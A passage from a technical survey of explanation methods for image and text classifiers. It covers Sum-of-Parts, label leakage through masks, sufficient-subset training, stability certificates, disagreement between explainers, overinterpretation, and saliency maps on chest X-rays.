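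You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for a function that adds 1 if the first two thirds of its features are all present and another 1 if the last two thirds are. They compute the bound for up to 20 features, find roughly exponential growth, and conjecture that it continues. This growth overstates the error on a typical mask, because the total covers every mask and each extra feature doubles the number of masks. With 18 features, giving every feature a credit of 0 produces a total error of 128 over 262,144 masks, or about 0.0005 per mask. But the errors all fall on masks that leave at least two thirds of the features visible, and the error for the complete input is 2.

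They prove that if the terms of a polynomial involve m different sets of features, the same m groups are enough to bring both the insertion error and the corresponding deletion error to 0. The proof uses groups that match the terms exactly, so it does not show that training will find them.

The Sum-of-Parts paper also uses the lower bound to explain why networks built on single features are inaccurate. This argument is weaker, because the theorem limits what the contributions can explain and implies little about accuracy. The weights θ may depend on the whole input, so such a network could make every prediction correctly even if its contributions fail to predict the effect of a mask.

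### How Sum-of-Parts makes a prediction

Sum-of-Parts (SOP) turns an existing classifier, called the backbone, into a self-attributing network in four steps:

1. The group generator, which includes a fine-tuned copy of most of the backbone, processes the whole picture and distributes attention over its patches, up to 20 times in different ways. Each time, the 20% of patches with the most attention become a group. For a picture of 196 patches, that is about 39, and the groups may overlap.
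2. The original backbone, which stays frozen, scores each group with the rest of the picture blacked out.
3. The group selector compares the backbone's internal representation of each masked picture with a representation of the class, and gives each group a weight.
4. SOP multiplies each group's score by its weight and adds up the results.

The selector calculates the weights with sparsemax, a function that can set a weight to exactly 0. If three groups match the class with strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, sparsemax gives them weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The more common softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, so the reader would have to consider all three groups.

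The generator learns to form groups from the class labels alone. Because of the 20% cut-off, a slight change in attention usually leaves the same patches selected, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. During training, Sum-of-Parts therefore multiplies each group's score by the attention on its selected patches minus the attention on the others. If the selected patches have 70% of the attention, the factor is 0.4. When a group helps the prediction, training increases this factor by moving more attention to its patches.

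SOP computes a weighted average rather than the sum in the theorem, because sparsemax weights are never negative and always add up to 1. If the zebra's three groups score 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, they add up to 0.8, but no weighted average can exceed 0.6. Equal weights give 0.27, a third of the correct score. The ranking of the classes would still be correct if every class's score shrank by the same factor. The head and body together also cover half the picture, so a group limited to 20% can't contain both.

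### Accuracy and the number of groups

You et al. tested SOP with a pre-2025 vision transformer backbone on one photograph per class from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. To make ordinary attribution methods comparable, they ran the backbone on only the top 20% of patches ranked by each method.

| Classifier | Error rate | IoU with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified backbone | 0.097 | – |
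| SOP | 0.267 | 0.630 |
| SHAP, converted | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| LIME, converted | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | 0.314 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.464 |

SOP is the most accurate of the self-attributing classifiers, but it makes nearly three times as many mistakes as its backbone. The gap was smaller on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, where SOP had an error of 0.366 and the backbone had 0.318. A converted version of RISE matched SOP's error.

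The comparison on photographs favours SOP in several ways. The converted methods had one group each, while SOP had up to 20. SOP's accuracy stopped improving at five groups. With two groups, its error was about 0.33, which is 6 percentage points higher than with five and no better than SHAP or LIME with one. SOP's advantage therefore seems to come from combining several groups, and its individual groups may be no better than the other methods'. SHAP and LIME also used only 20 runs of the classifier to compute each ranking, and the version of FRESH in the table used the frozen backbone instead of a classifier trained on the selected parts.

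SOP's IoU is high partly because You and colleagues blurred the attention over neighbouring patches to get more connected groups. A later section covers whether experts find the groups meaningful.

The groups can help people look for flaws in how the classifier makes predictions. On average, objects made up 64.9% of the groups when SOP's prediction was correct and 57.3% when it was wrong. You et al. suspect that relying on the background leads to mistakes, but small objects may also be harder to classify and leave more background in any group of fixed size. Comparing pictures with objects of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

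### When the mask gives away the label

A generator that processes the whole picture can pass the answer to the classifier through the shape of the mask. Suppose it keeps the top left corner of every zebra photograph and the bottom right corner of every horse photograph. A classifier trained together with it could learn this code and always be right, even if the corners show only sky. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that popular methods that train the two parts together let explanations encode predictions in this way.

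Leakage can also make an important feature disappear from the explanation. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20 °C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at higher temperatures. Temperature matters every day. But if the selector replaces it with 0 on every warm day, the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm". The predictor then loses no accuracy, and the explanation leaves out temperature on those days.

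One remedy, used in Jethani and colleagues' method REAL-X, is to train the predictor first, on randomly masked inputs, so that it cannot adapt to the selector's choices. The predictor must then handle every possible combination of visible features. Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace hidden features with random values drawn from the data, so that no particular value signals that a feature is hidden. They draw each feature separately, which can produce unnatural combinations, such as a freezing day with high iced tea sales. A predictor could in principle learn to detect these combinations, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments.

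SOP's frozen backbone gives some protection against leakage, because it cannot learn to read a label encoded in the masks. You et al. also tested for leakage by training new networks to predict the label from the masks alone. With 1,000 classes, guessing is right 0.10% of the time. A convolutional network also reached 0.10% on SOP's masks, compared with 13.40% on masks from FullGrad, a converted gradient method. A simple linear model reached 2.62% on SOP's masks and did about as well on most of the other methods' masks. SOP's masks therefore seem to carry a little information about the label, but far too little to explain SOP's accuracy.

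This test covers only the shape of the masks. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which a selector leaks if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label. SOP's generator might recognise a zebra from the whole picture and then choose patches of fence that the backbone happens to score highly for "zebra". The mask's shape would not reveal the label, but the group would still poorly explain how SOP recognised the zebra.

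Leakage also affects tests of explanations. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class and badly distort the result. In ROAR, for example, a retrained network may recognise the class from the outline of the masked region. Its accuracy then stays high, which makes a good attribution method look bad.

### Voids and clusters in maps of the universe

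Weiqiu You and colleagues also applied SOP to cosmology. The inputs were simulated weak lensing maps, which show how mass is distributed across the sky. Astronomers make real ones by measuring how gravity distorts the apparent shapes of galaxies. The backbone was a convolutional network that uses a map to estimate Ωₘ, the average density of matter in the universe, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly that matter is spread.

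They sorted SOP's groups into voids, which are large regions with little matter, and clusters, which are small regions with a lot of it.

| Average weight | For Ωₘ | For σ₈ |
|---|---|---|
| Voids | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Voids had higher weights than clusters for both properties, which agrees with an earlier study of maps with little noise. You et al. point out that voids also cover much more of the sky, so their larger role may be unsurprising.

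The result for clusters is less secure. In a 2023 version of the work, described on the researchers' blog, DebugML, clusters had higher weights for σ₈, but in the 2025 paper they have higher weights for Ωₘ. The cluster label is also loose, because the paper's main measure of how well groups match these structures counts a group as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are very bright. Nearly all of the group can therefore be something else. Since the weight belongs to the whole group, it doesn't show whether the bright pixels were responsible for it.

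SOP's mean squared error on these maps was 0.025, compared with 0.009 for the backbone. The weights therefore describe a less accurate model than the backbone, which cosmologists would otherwise use, and the backbone may rely on different structures.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

You et al. describe the explanations of self-attributing networks as faithful by construction. This is correct for the final sum, because SOP computes its output from the weights and group scores in the explanation. The weighted scores add up to the output exactly, and there is no separate approximation that could be wrong.

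In the blog's example of a goldfish photograph, two groups that contained most of the fish contributed 0.185 and 0.155 to "goldfish", a total of 0.340, while another group contributed 0.340 to "hen". The sum shows exactly how close SOP came to a mistake, but not why the backbone scored that group as a hen. The backbone is still a network with millions of parameters, and its input is now a picture that is 80% black. Classifiers can respond strangely to such pictures, as the section on extremal perturbations described. Explaining the group's score would require LIME, ReX or some other method, which would bring back the uncertainty that the sum was meant to remove.

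The choice of groups is unexplained too. The generator processes the whole picture, so changing a patch outside every group could make it choose different groups and thereby change the prediction. A user who sees only the groups cannot rule this out. FRESH has the same weakness because its extractor can read the entire text.

SOP also explains only its own predictions. Its groups cannot be used as the reasons for a decision that the unmodified backbone has already made, because the backbone made that decision from the whole picture at once. A new system could use SOP to get an exact sum over groups, but it would make about 17 more mistakes per 100 photographs, which seems like a lot for most applications.

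### Training a network to mark a sufficient group

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) object that self-explaining networks usually treat a prediction as a sum of independent contributions and so may miss interactions. Their alternative, sufficient subset training (SST), teaches a network to mark a small sufficient group alongside each prediction. They prove that finding the smallest such group in a trained network is NP-complete even with a single fixed baseline, which is a reason to have the network learn to mark groups during training.

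An SST network has two outputs, the usual class scores and a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the group. The network then runs again with the other features changed, and training minimises

prediction error + λ × error on the changed input + ξ × sum of the feature numbers.

The middle term penalises groups that change the network's own prediction, and the last term penalises large groups. The features outside a group can take a fixed baseline value, random values, or the most damaging values that an automated attack can find within a small range of the originals. These options correspond respectively to plain sufficiency, sufficiency with high probability, and a limited form of strict sufficiency.

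Bassan and colleagues used the attack version to train a ResNet50 on ImageNet and compared it with methods that explain an ordinary ResNet50. SIS, one of these methods, searches for small sufficient groups after training.

| Method | Share of the input in the group | Prediction survives the attack | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 |
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 |
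| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 |

SST is by far the fastest, and its accuracy fell by only 4.7 percentage points. But its tiny groups are less impressive than ReX's average of 3.3%, because the attack changes each of the other pixels only slightly, leaving most of the picture recognisable. SIS kept 0.15% of the input fixed, and 77.3% of predictions still survived the attack. Most predictions apparently pass this test with almost nothing held fixed, so passing it is weak evidence that the marked pixels matter.

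Results on handwritten digits show how much the test affects the size of the group. With the attack, SST needed 1.4% of the pixels, but with all other pixels set to black it needed 23.7%. With random values it needed only 0.65%, about five pixels, and the prediction stayed the same 99.1% of the time. It is hard to see how five pixels surrounded by noise could identify a handwritten digit unless the choice of pixels signals the answer. SST trains the prediction and the group together, the arrangement Jethani and colleagues warned about. Training a separate network on the masks alone, as You and colleagues did for SOP, would help show whether the masks signal the answer.

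SST also differs from SOP in that its network predicts from the whole picture and produces the group as a second output. Training encourages the group to be sufficient but does not guarantee that it is. On ImageNet, about one group in five failed the attack test. With a fixed baseline, a user can check a group by running the network once more. SOP does not need this check because it computes its prediction from the groups, but it loses more accuracy by doing so.

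## Certificates that a selected group is stable

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision transformer that recognises a loggerhead sea turtle in a photograph. The patches LIME selected are sufficient for this prediction, since the model gives the same answer when only they are visible, but uncovering three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef".

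Researchers use the word "stable" for at least four properties of an explanation. It can survive another run of the same method, a small change to the input, a switch to a different method, or the addition of more features to the selected group. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an edge detector gives the same map on every run, but the classifier's prediction from the marked pixels may change as soon as more of the picture is shown. The discussion of XRAI covered small changes to the input, which can alter a gradient map drastically. The turtle explanation fails when features are added, and Jin and colleagues offer certificates, or mathematically proven guarantees, for this kind of stability.

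### Hard and soft stability

The test starts from a picture in which only the selected group G is visible and uncovers up to r further features. G is hard stable at radius r if the prediction stays the same whichever features these are. Soft stability replaces this yes or no with a stability rate,

τᵣ = P(the picture with G′ visible gets the same prediction as the picture with G visible),

where G′ is a random choice from all the groups that contain G and at most r other features. Every such group is equally likely, including G itself. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability.

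The zebra's head and body score 0.6 alone, 0.9 with the grass and 0.5 with the fence. The last score is below the threshold of 0.55, so the group is not hard stable even at radius 1. Its rate at that radius is 2/3, since two of the three masks give "zebra". Radius 2 adds the full picture, which scores 0.8, and the rate rises to 3/4. A larger radius is always a harder test for hard stability, but the rate can rise or fall. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that calculates the rate separately for each number of added features and keeps the lowest. The head and body then have a rate of 1/2 at both radii.

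| Group | Prediction from the group alone | Rate at radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (head, body) | zebra | 2/3 | 3/4 | – |
| A, B, C (with grass) | zebra | 1 | – | – |
| D (fence) | something else | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

The fence is hard stable at radius 2 even though it counts against "zebra", because the definition compares each enlarged group with the group alone, not with the full picture. The classifier outputs "something else" for the fence alone and for the fence with any two other regions. A certificate is therefore useful only together with a check that the group gives the original prediction, which takes one run of the classifier.

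The radius is also easy to misread, because it is the maximum number of patches added and a typical group may add far fewer. Jin and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches and selected 49, which left 147 to add. At radius 3, about 98% of the possible groups add exactly three patches. At radius 100, a random group typically adds only about 74, because there are far more ways to choose about half of the 147 patches than to choose 100. The rate at radius 100 is therefore practically the same as if a coin flip decided whether to uncover each remaining patch.

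### Smoothing the classifier

Checking hard stability directly means trying every possible addition. With 147 patches left, there are 529,543 ways to add up to three. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, avoid this search by changing the classifier. Their method, MuS, replaces a classifier h with

f(x) = the average of h(x × s) over random masks s,

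where each feature stays in the mask with probability λ. A smaller λ means stronger smoothing.

Suppose we uncover one more patch. It can make a difference only in the masks that keep it, which are a fraction λ of the total, and in each of those it can change a class probability by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most λ. This is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a function can change. Adding r patches can lower the leading class by at most λr and raise the runner-up by the same amount, so the prediction is safe up to the radius

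r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes when only the group is visible. If they are 0.7 and 0.2 and λ is 1/8, the group is hard stable at radius 2. This holds for every possible addition, without any sampling.

Averaging over all masks would take 2ⁿ runs for n features if each feature were kept or dropped independently. The bound doesn't need independence, so Xue and colleagues use a small set of linked masks. They give every feature a fixed position on a circle, turn the circle in equal steps, and at each step keep the features that fall within a fixed arc covering a fraction λ of the circle. With 64 steps and λ = 1/4, each feature is visible in exactly 16 masks, and 64 runs give the exact average.

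The guarantee is weak, because p₁ − p₂ can't exceed 1 and the radius therefore can't exceed 1/(2λ). The largest possible radius is 1 at λ = 1/2 and 4 at λ = 1/8. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate. Xue and colleagues divided photographs into 64 patches and usually selected a quarter of them. With λ = 1/8, this left the classifier an average of two visible patches. They retrained their models on masked inputs, but accuracy still fell as λ decreased, much more for ResNet50 than for a vision transformer or the language model RoBERTa.

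The zebra classifier shows why accuracy falls. The head and body are visible together in only λ² of the masks, so the smoothed score is

0.6λ² if A and B are both visible, + 0.3λ if C is visible, − 0.1λ if D is visible.

At λ = 1/2, the full picture scores 0.25. If the threshold stays at 0.55, the smoothed classifier never predicts "zebra".

The certified radii were also much smaller than they needed to be. When Xue and colleagues searched 250 photographs for additions that changed the prediction, they often found none within a radius of half the picture. Such a search can miss harmful additions, so the true radii may be somewhat smaller, but the gap is too large for missed additions to explain all of it.

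### Estimating the rate by sampling

Jin and colleagues' Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) leaves the classifier unchanged. It draws N random groups that contain the selected one and at most r other features, runs the classifier on each, and reports the fraction that keep the prediction. This estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 150 runs. If the prediction stays the same in 141 of them, the estimate is 0.94, and the true rate is probably at least 0.84. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so a large picture needs no more runs than a small one.

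SCA's test for hard stability needs fewer runs. If every sampled group keeps the prediction and

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε),

then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of all the groups change it. With both set to 0.1, 22 runs are enough, because if more than 10% of the groups changed the prediction, 22 random ones would all pass less than 10% of the time.

This is a statistical claim about most groups, whereas hard stability is a claim about all of them. Suppose that exactly one of the 147 remaining patches changes the prediction when added alone. The selected group is then not hard stable at radius 1, but 22 random draws miss that patch about 86% of the time. Sampling is unnecessary at this radius, because testing every patch proves whether the group is hard stable for the original classifier. This takes 147 runs, slightly fewer than the 150 SCA uses to estimate the rate. Sampling becomes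 worthwhile from radius 2, where there are 10,878 possible additions.

The rate can stay high at larger radii even if the same patch changes the prediction whenever it is visible. If no other patch changes the prediction, the rate at radius 3 is still 98%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and do not protect against a deliberately chosen addition, so they may not be enough where the stakes are high.

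### Results on photographs and tweets

Jin and colleagues certified groups in 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. Each group contained the quarter of the patches or words with the highest attributions. The models were a vision transformer, ResNet50 and ResNet18 for photographs and RoBERTa for text, all from before 2025.

On photographs, groups from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than groups from integrated gradients and another gradient method, and all four did better than random selection. LIME and SHAP may do better because they choose patches by hiding others, and so already measure how the classifier responds to partly covered pictures. On tweets, the methods had similar rates. SCA usually gave stronger guarantees than MuS, which cannot certify anything beyond a radius of 1/(2λ). On text, though, MuS was sometimes competitive at small radii with strong smoothing.

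Smoothing can also make a classifier more stable before SCA tests it. Jin and colleagues tried mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, on 200 photographs and 200 tweets with randomly selected groups. It generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for the two ResNets, and reduced accuracy only slightly. The transformers lost accuracy more gradually as the smoothing increased, probably because their training had included random masking.

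A higher rate after smoothing may not be an improvement, because at λ = 0 the classifier gives the same answer for every input and every group is perfectly stable. Mild smoothing can also make a group less stable. At λ = 0.9, the zebra's head and body alone score 0.486, below the threshold, while the full picture still scores 0.666. This lowers the group's rate at radius 2 from 3/4 to 1/2.

Jin and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the stability rate by λ. A guaranteed rate of 0.8 would become 0.9 at λ = 0.5. The theorem assumes that the group's distance from the decision boundary stays the same, which is not true of the zebra's head and body. Its proof also leaves out interactions between selected and added features. If the head is selected and we add the body, the proof's formula gives a change of 0, but the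 score rises by 0.6. Including these interactions would weaken the bound but preserve the factor λ. The experiments therefore support mild smoothing better than the theorem does.

### Running the method again

SCA takes the selected group as given, but a method that samples at random may select a different one next time. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method repeatedly on the same input and treat each feature's attribution as a distribution instead of a single number. They measure the separation of two features with

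d(p, q) = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher),

where p and q are the features' distributions, and the lower and higher curves are chosen at each point. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the distance between them is 0.81 when their means are two standard deviations apart. It reaches 0.9, the threshold Conti and colleagues use, when the means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In Knab and colleagues' experiment with LIME on photographs, the coefficients had an average standard deviation of about 0.011 between runs, so two segments would need coefficients about 0.03 apart for their order to count as reliable.

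An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the top k features are all separated from one another by at least the threshold. A separate measure for groups requires only that every selected feature be separated from every unselected one. In the zebra example, the head, body and grass all have a LIME coefficient of 0.3 and the fence has −0.1. Sampling noise would keep changing the order of the first three, so k would be only 1, but the three as a group would be clearly separated from the fence.

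Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on 50 examples from each of four tabular datasets, including medical records and customer accounts. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in 74% of the heart disease examples and in 96% to 100% of those from the other three datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP used enough samples to give practically the same numbers every time. When LIME was run on the customer accounts, the top six features formed a separate group in about 60% of the examples and the top four in only about 30%, so a user could report the top six with more confidence than the top four.

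The measure depends on how much computation each method uses, since more samples narrow the distributions and separate even tiny differences. Fixing the random seed would separate the distributions completely without making the explanations more accurate. A low k is also not necessarily a fault, because if the classifier gives two features equal importance, a faithful method with some sampling noise should be unable to order them. Conti and colleagues have tested the measure only on tabular data.

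### Changing the method

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists who use explanations said they almost always compare several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, but 24 of them considered the numbers themselves not comparable between methods.

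Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on both feature and rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

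On photographs, explanation methods agreed far more when they used superpixels than when they used single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, using the same superpixels to explain a ResNet-18, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, both using single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units may matter. Grouping probably helps, but LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related methods, and the study did not add up the gradient maps over the same superpixels, so it can't separate the effect of the groups from the effect of the methods.

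More recent measurements on medical images fall between these extremes. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smears, found an average IoU of 0.58 and a rank correlation of 0.52 between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP agreed least, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so their similar formulas don't guarantee similar results. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), also on malaria, Grad-CAM and a related method, Score-CAM, disagreed over large connected regions, while integrated gradients and SHAP differed in scattered dots. Averaging over superpixels might remove much of the scattered disagreement, but not disagreement over a whole region.

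Two methods can disagree without either being wrong when they measure different things. For example, removing one region at a time gives the zebra's head twice the importance of the grass, but their Shapley shares are equal. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, perturbations and definition of the value of a set of visible features. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same score and use features of the same size.

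*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) comes close to meeting these conditions. It compared two ways of estimating the same Shapley values for database columns. The two methods often agreed perfectly on the top columns but differed on a few tasks. In those cases at least one estimate must have been inaccurate, and more samples might show which.

Practitioners rarely had such a reason for choosing between methods. In Krishna and colleagues' second study, participants saw pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether the COMPAS algorithm would rate a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. In 86% of the responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

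### Stable groups that are wrong

Agreement between runs or methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Conti and colleagues point out that a method can reach the highest possible k by returning the same arbitrary, distinct numbers every time. Real methods can come close to this. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared the word rankings that attribution methods gave for different classes of the same text. For three methods, including raw attention weights, the rank correlation was close to 1, so their explanations hardly depended on the class being explained.

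Developers can even produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a network's training objective, with an adjustable weight. This training may make the network simpler and therefore easier to explain, but the resulting agreement is no longer independent evidence that the methods are correct.

Stability also may not carry over to another network. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), the maps were consistent among networks of one architecture but only moderately correlated between architectures. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that researchers should report stability for each combination of model and method. An SCA certificate is even narrower, since it covers only one group in one picture and one way of hiding the rest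 of that picture.

A group can be stable because of how the rest of the image is hidden. Jin and colleagues set hidden patches to zero, and Jain and colleagues found that black patches can push a ResNet towards classes such as "crossword puzzle". If a group gets that label because of the black squares around it, revealing three more patches of the photograph may well leave the label unchanged.

A group can be stable and give the original prediction but still be misleading. Xue and colleagues note that selecting the whole picture is always stable, because there is nothing left to add. Much smaller groups can also mislead. For example, a classifier might predict "polar bear" whenever it detects any snow, and an explanation might select the bear and one snowy patch beside it. This group gives the original prediction and is hard stable at every radius, even though the bear contributes nothing.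 SCA would give the explanation a perfect rate, but covering the bear and running the classifier again would show that the snowy patch is enough.

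## Whether the selected regions are meaningful to people

Many people would find the bear and its snowy patch a reasonable explanation, even though the bear contributes nothing. A correct explanation can also look like nonsense. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation may not lower accuracy on new pictures, because the meaningless pattern can occur throughout a dataset, including the pictures reserved for testing.

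### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues looked for small sufficient groups in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their search starts from the whole picture and replaces one pixel at a time with the dataset's average colour, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least. The last pixels to be replaced form the group. With 1,024 pixels, this takes about half a million runs of the classifier per picture. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they used the gradients of the classifier's score to remove many pixels at once. This faster search still guarantees a sufficient group, but the group may be larger than necessary.

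On average, less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture was enough for 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of each picture, about 51 pixels, and measured the accuracy of three networks of the time.

| Network | Whole pictures | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on the chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
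| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels alone than on the whole pictures. Four people who looked at 100 pictures showing only the chosen pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time on average, where guessing gives 10%. People get about 94% right on whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Only four people took part, but the gap between their accuracy and 94% is very large.

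On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph to reach 90% confidence. The group for a pizza lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and the group for a traffic light consisted of pixels in the sky.

Carter et al. also conclude that the chosen pixels carry real signals in the dataset, because new networks could learn from them. This is less certain, because the pixels were chosen to support the first network's predictions, so their positions may leak the label to a new network. Pixels chosen with one ResNet18 gave that network an accuracy of 94.8%, but another ResNet18, trained in the same way on whole pictures, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter et al. take this to mean that a network can learn many different patterns from the same dataset. The leakage test from You et al. would help distinguish real signals from leaked labels.

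The position of the pixels is also weak evidence. On ImageNet the groups clustered along the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues attribute to the network's reliance on backgrounds. But the fast search also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower search had found groups elsewhere. The border pixels are sufficient in both cases, but the search method itself may explain why they were selected over other pixels.

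### Larger groups and better groups

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy and needed larger groups than a single network, probably because a group that is sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for another. The second remedy, input dropout, sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It also made the groups larger. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures damaged by noise, blur and similar effects.

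They count the larger groups as an improvement because people recognised more when more pixels were visible. However, the participants saw only groups from single networks. An ensemble's group might just combine several meaningless groups and might be no easier to recognise.

Group size is also an unreliable sign that a classifier has made a mistake. Carter and colleagues found smaller groups for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but the ReX study of 15 networks found larger groups for wrong predictions. The two studies used different networks and pictures. Carter and colleagues also required each group to reach a fixed confidence, while ReX required only that it produce the same prediction. Anyone using group size to warn of mistakes would have to calibrate the warning for each classifier and search method.

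Newer architectures can also make the same prediction from very little of the picture. The EVA networks, which are large vision transformers from before 2025, did so in that ReX study. But those results are only about the size of the groups, and people might still recognise what is in them.

If a classifier relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation has to look meaningless. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to match human expectations may mislead users into thinking that a model works as intended. Extremal perturbations can return only smooth regions, and LIME with SAM's segments can return only whole objects or large parts of them. Neither could show 51 scattered pixels, even if the classifier used nothing else. However, a search over single pixels can find odd combinations, like the swirls on the rim of the cup, that trigger a network but would never appear in an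 ordinary photograph. A scattered group is therefore good evidence of what the classifier accepts, but weaker evidence of what it normally uses.

### What overlap with the object can show

IoU with a human outline has the same problem, because it favours explanations that look sensible. Suppose a second zebra classifier gives a score of 0.8 whenever the grass is visible and 0 otherwise. An explanation that wrongly marks the head and body has an IoU of 1 with the zebra's outline, while the correct explanation, which marks the grass, has an IoU of 0. A high IoU is a sign of a faithful explanation only if the classifier uses the animal, and whether it does is usually what the user is trying to find out.

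The result also depends on what kind of group the method looks for. If a sufficient group covers 3% of the picture and lies entirely inside an animal that covers 30%, its IoU with the animal is only 0.1, even though the group may correctly show which pixels are enough for the prediction.

Overlap is better evidence when the experimenter controls where the relevant information is, as in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs. In ordinary photographs, the background can contain much of the same information as the object, and the annotation doesn't show which of them the classifier learned to use.

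Visual inspection can also conflict with tests on the classifier. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) scored maps of chest X-rays by how quickly the class probability recovered as more of the picture became visible. Guided integrated gradients did best with 0.735. Revealing the picture in a random order scored 0.683, ahead of XRAI (0.610) and Grad-CAM (0.594), although their maps had looked more focused and easier to understand. The paper advises caution with the score, which seems sensible because a random order may do well simply by spreading the visible pixels over the whole picture. But the conflict is no reason to trust the maps that look better.

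### Heat maps and radiologists

A doctor might use a saliency map to check whether a network relies on the same part of an X-ray as the doctor does (Harvard Medical School, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*). In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods consistently did worse.

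Grad-CAM's shortfall was largest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes. This could come from the method itself, because its maps are too coarse to trace a small outline precisely. Grad-CAM also located conditions better when the network was more confident, which could mean that the network is more confident when it has found the diseased area.

A poor match could therefore mean either that the map misrepresents the network or that the network relies on something other than the disease. The map does not help a doctor check a single diagnosis unless the doctor can tell which is the case.

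A self-explaining classifier removes some of this uncertainty. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) describes one that works on patches, like BagNet, and tests it against expert outlines for the same kind of task. One measure is the hit rate, the proportion of X-rays in which the highest point of the map lies inside the expert's outline. A miss is then more likely to come from a fault in the classifier than in the map.

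MedicalPatchNet also lost little accuracy. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random X-ray with the condition scores higher than a random one without it, was 0.907 for the ten conditions with outlines, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network, EfficientNetV2-S. For all 14 conditions in the dataset, the figures were 0.902 and 0.911. Sum-of-Parts lost far more accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so how much a self-explaining classifier loses probably depends on how much the task requires combining distant parts of the picture.

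### Groups that experts use

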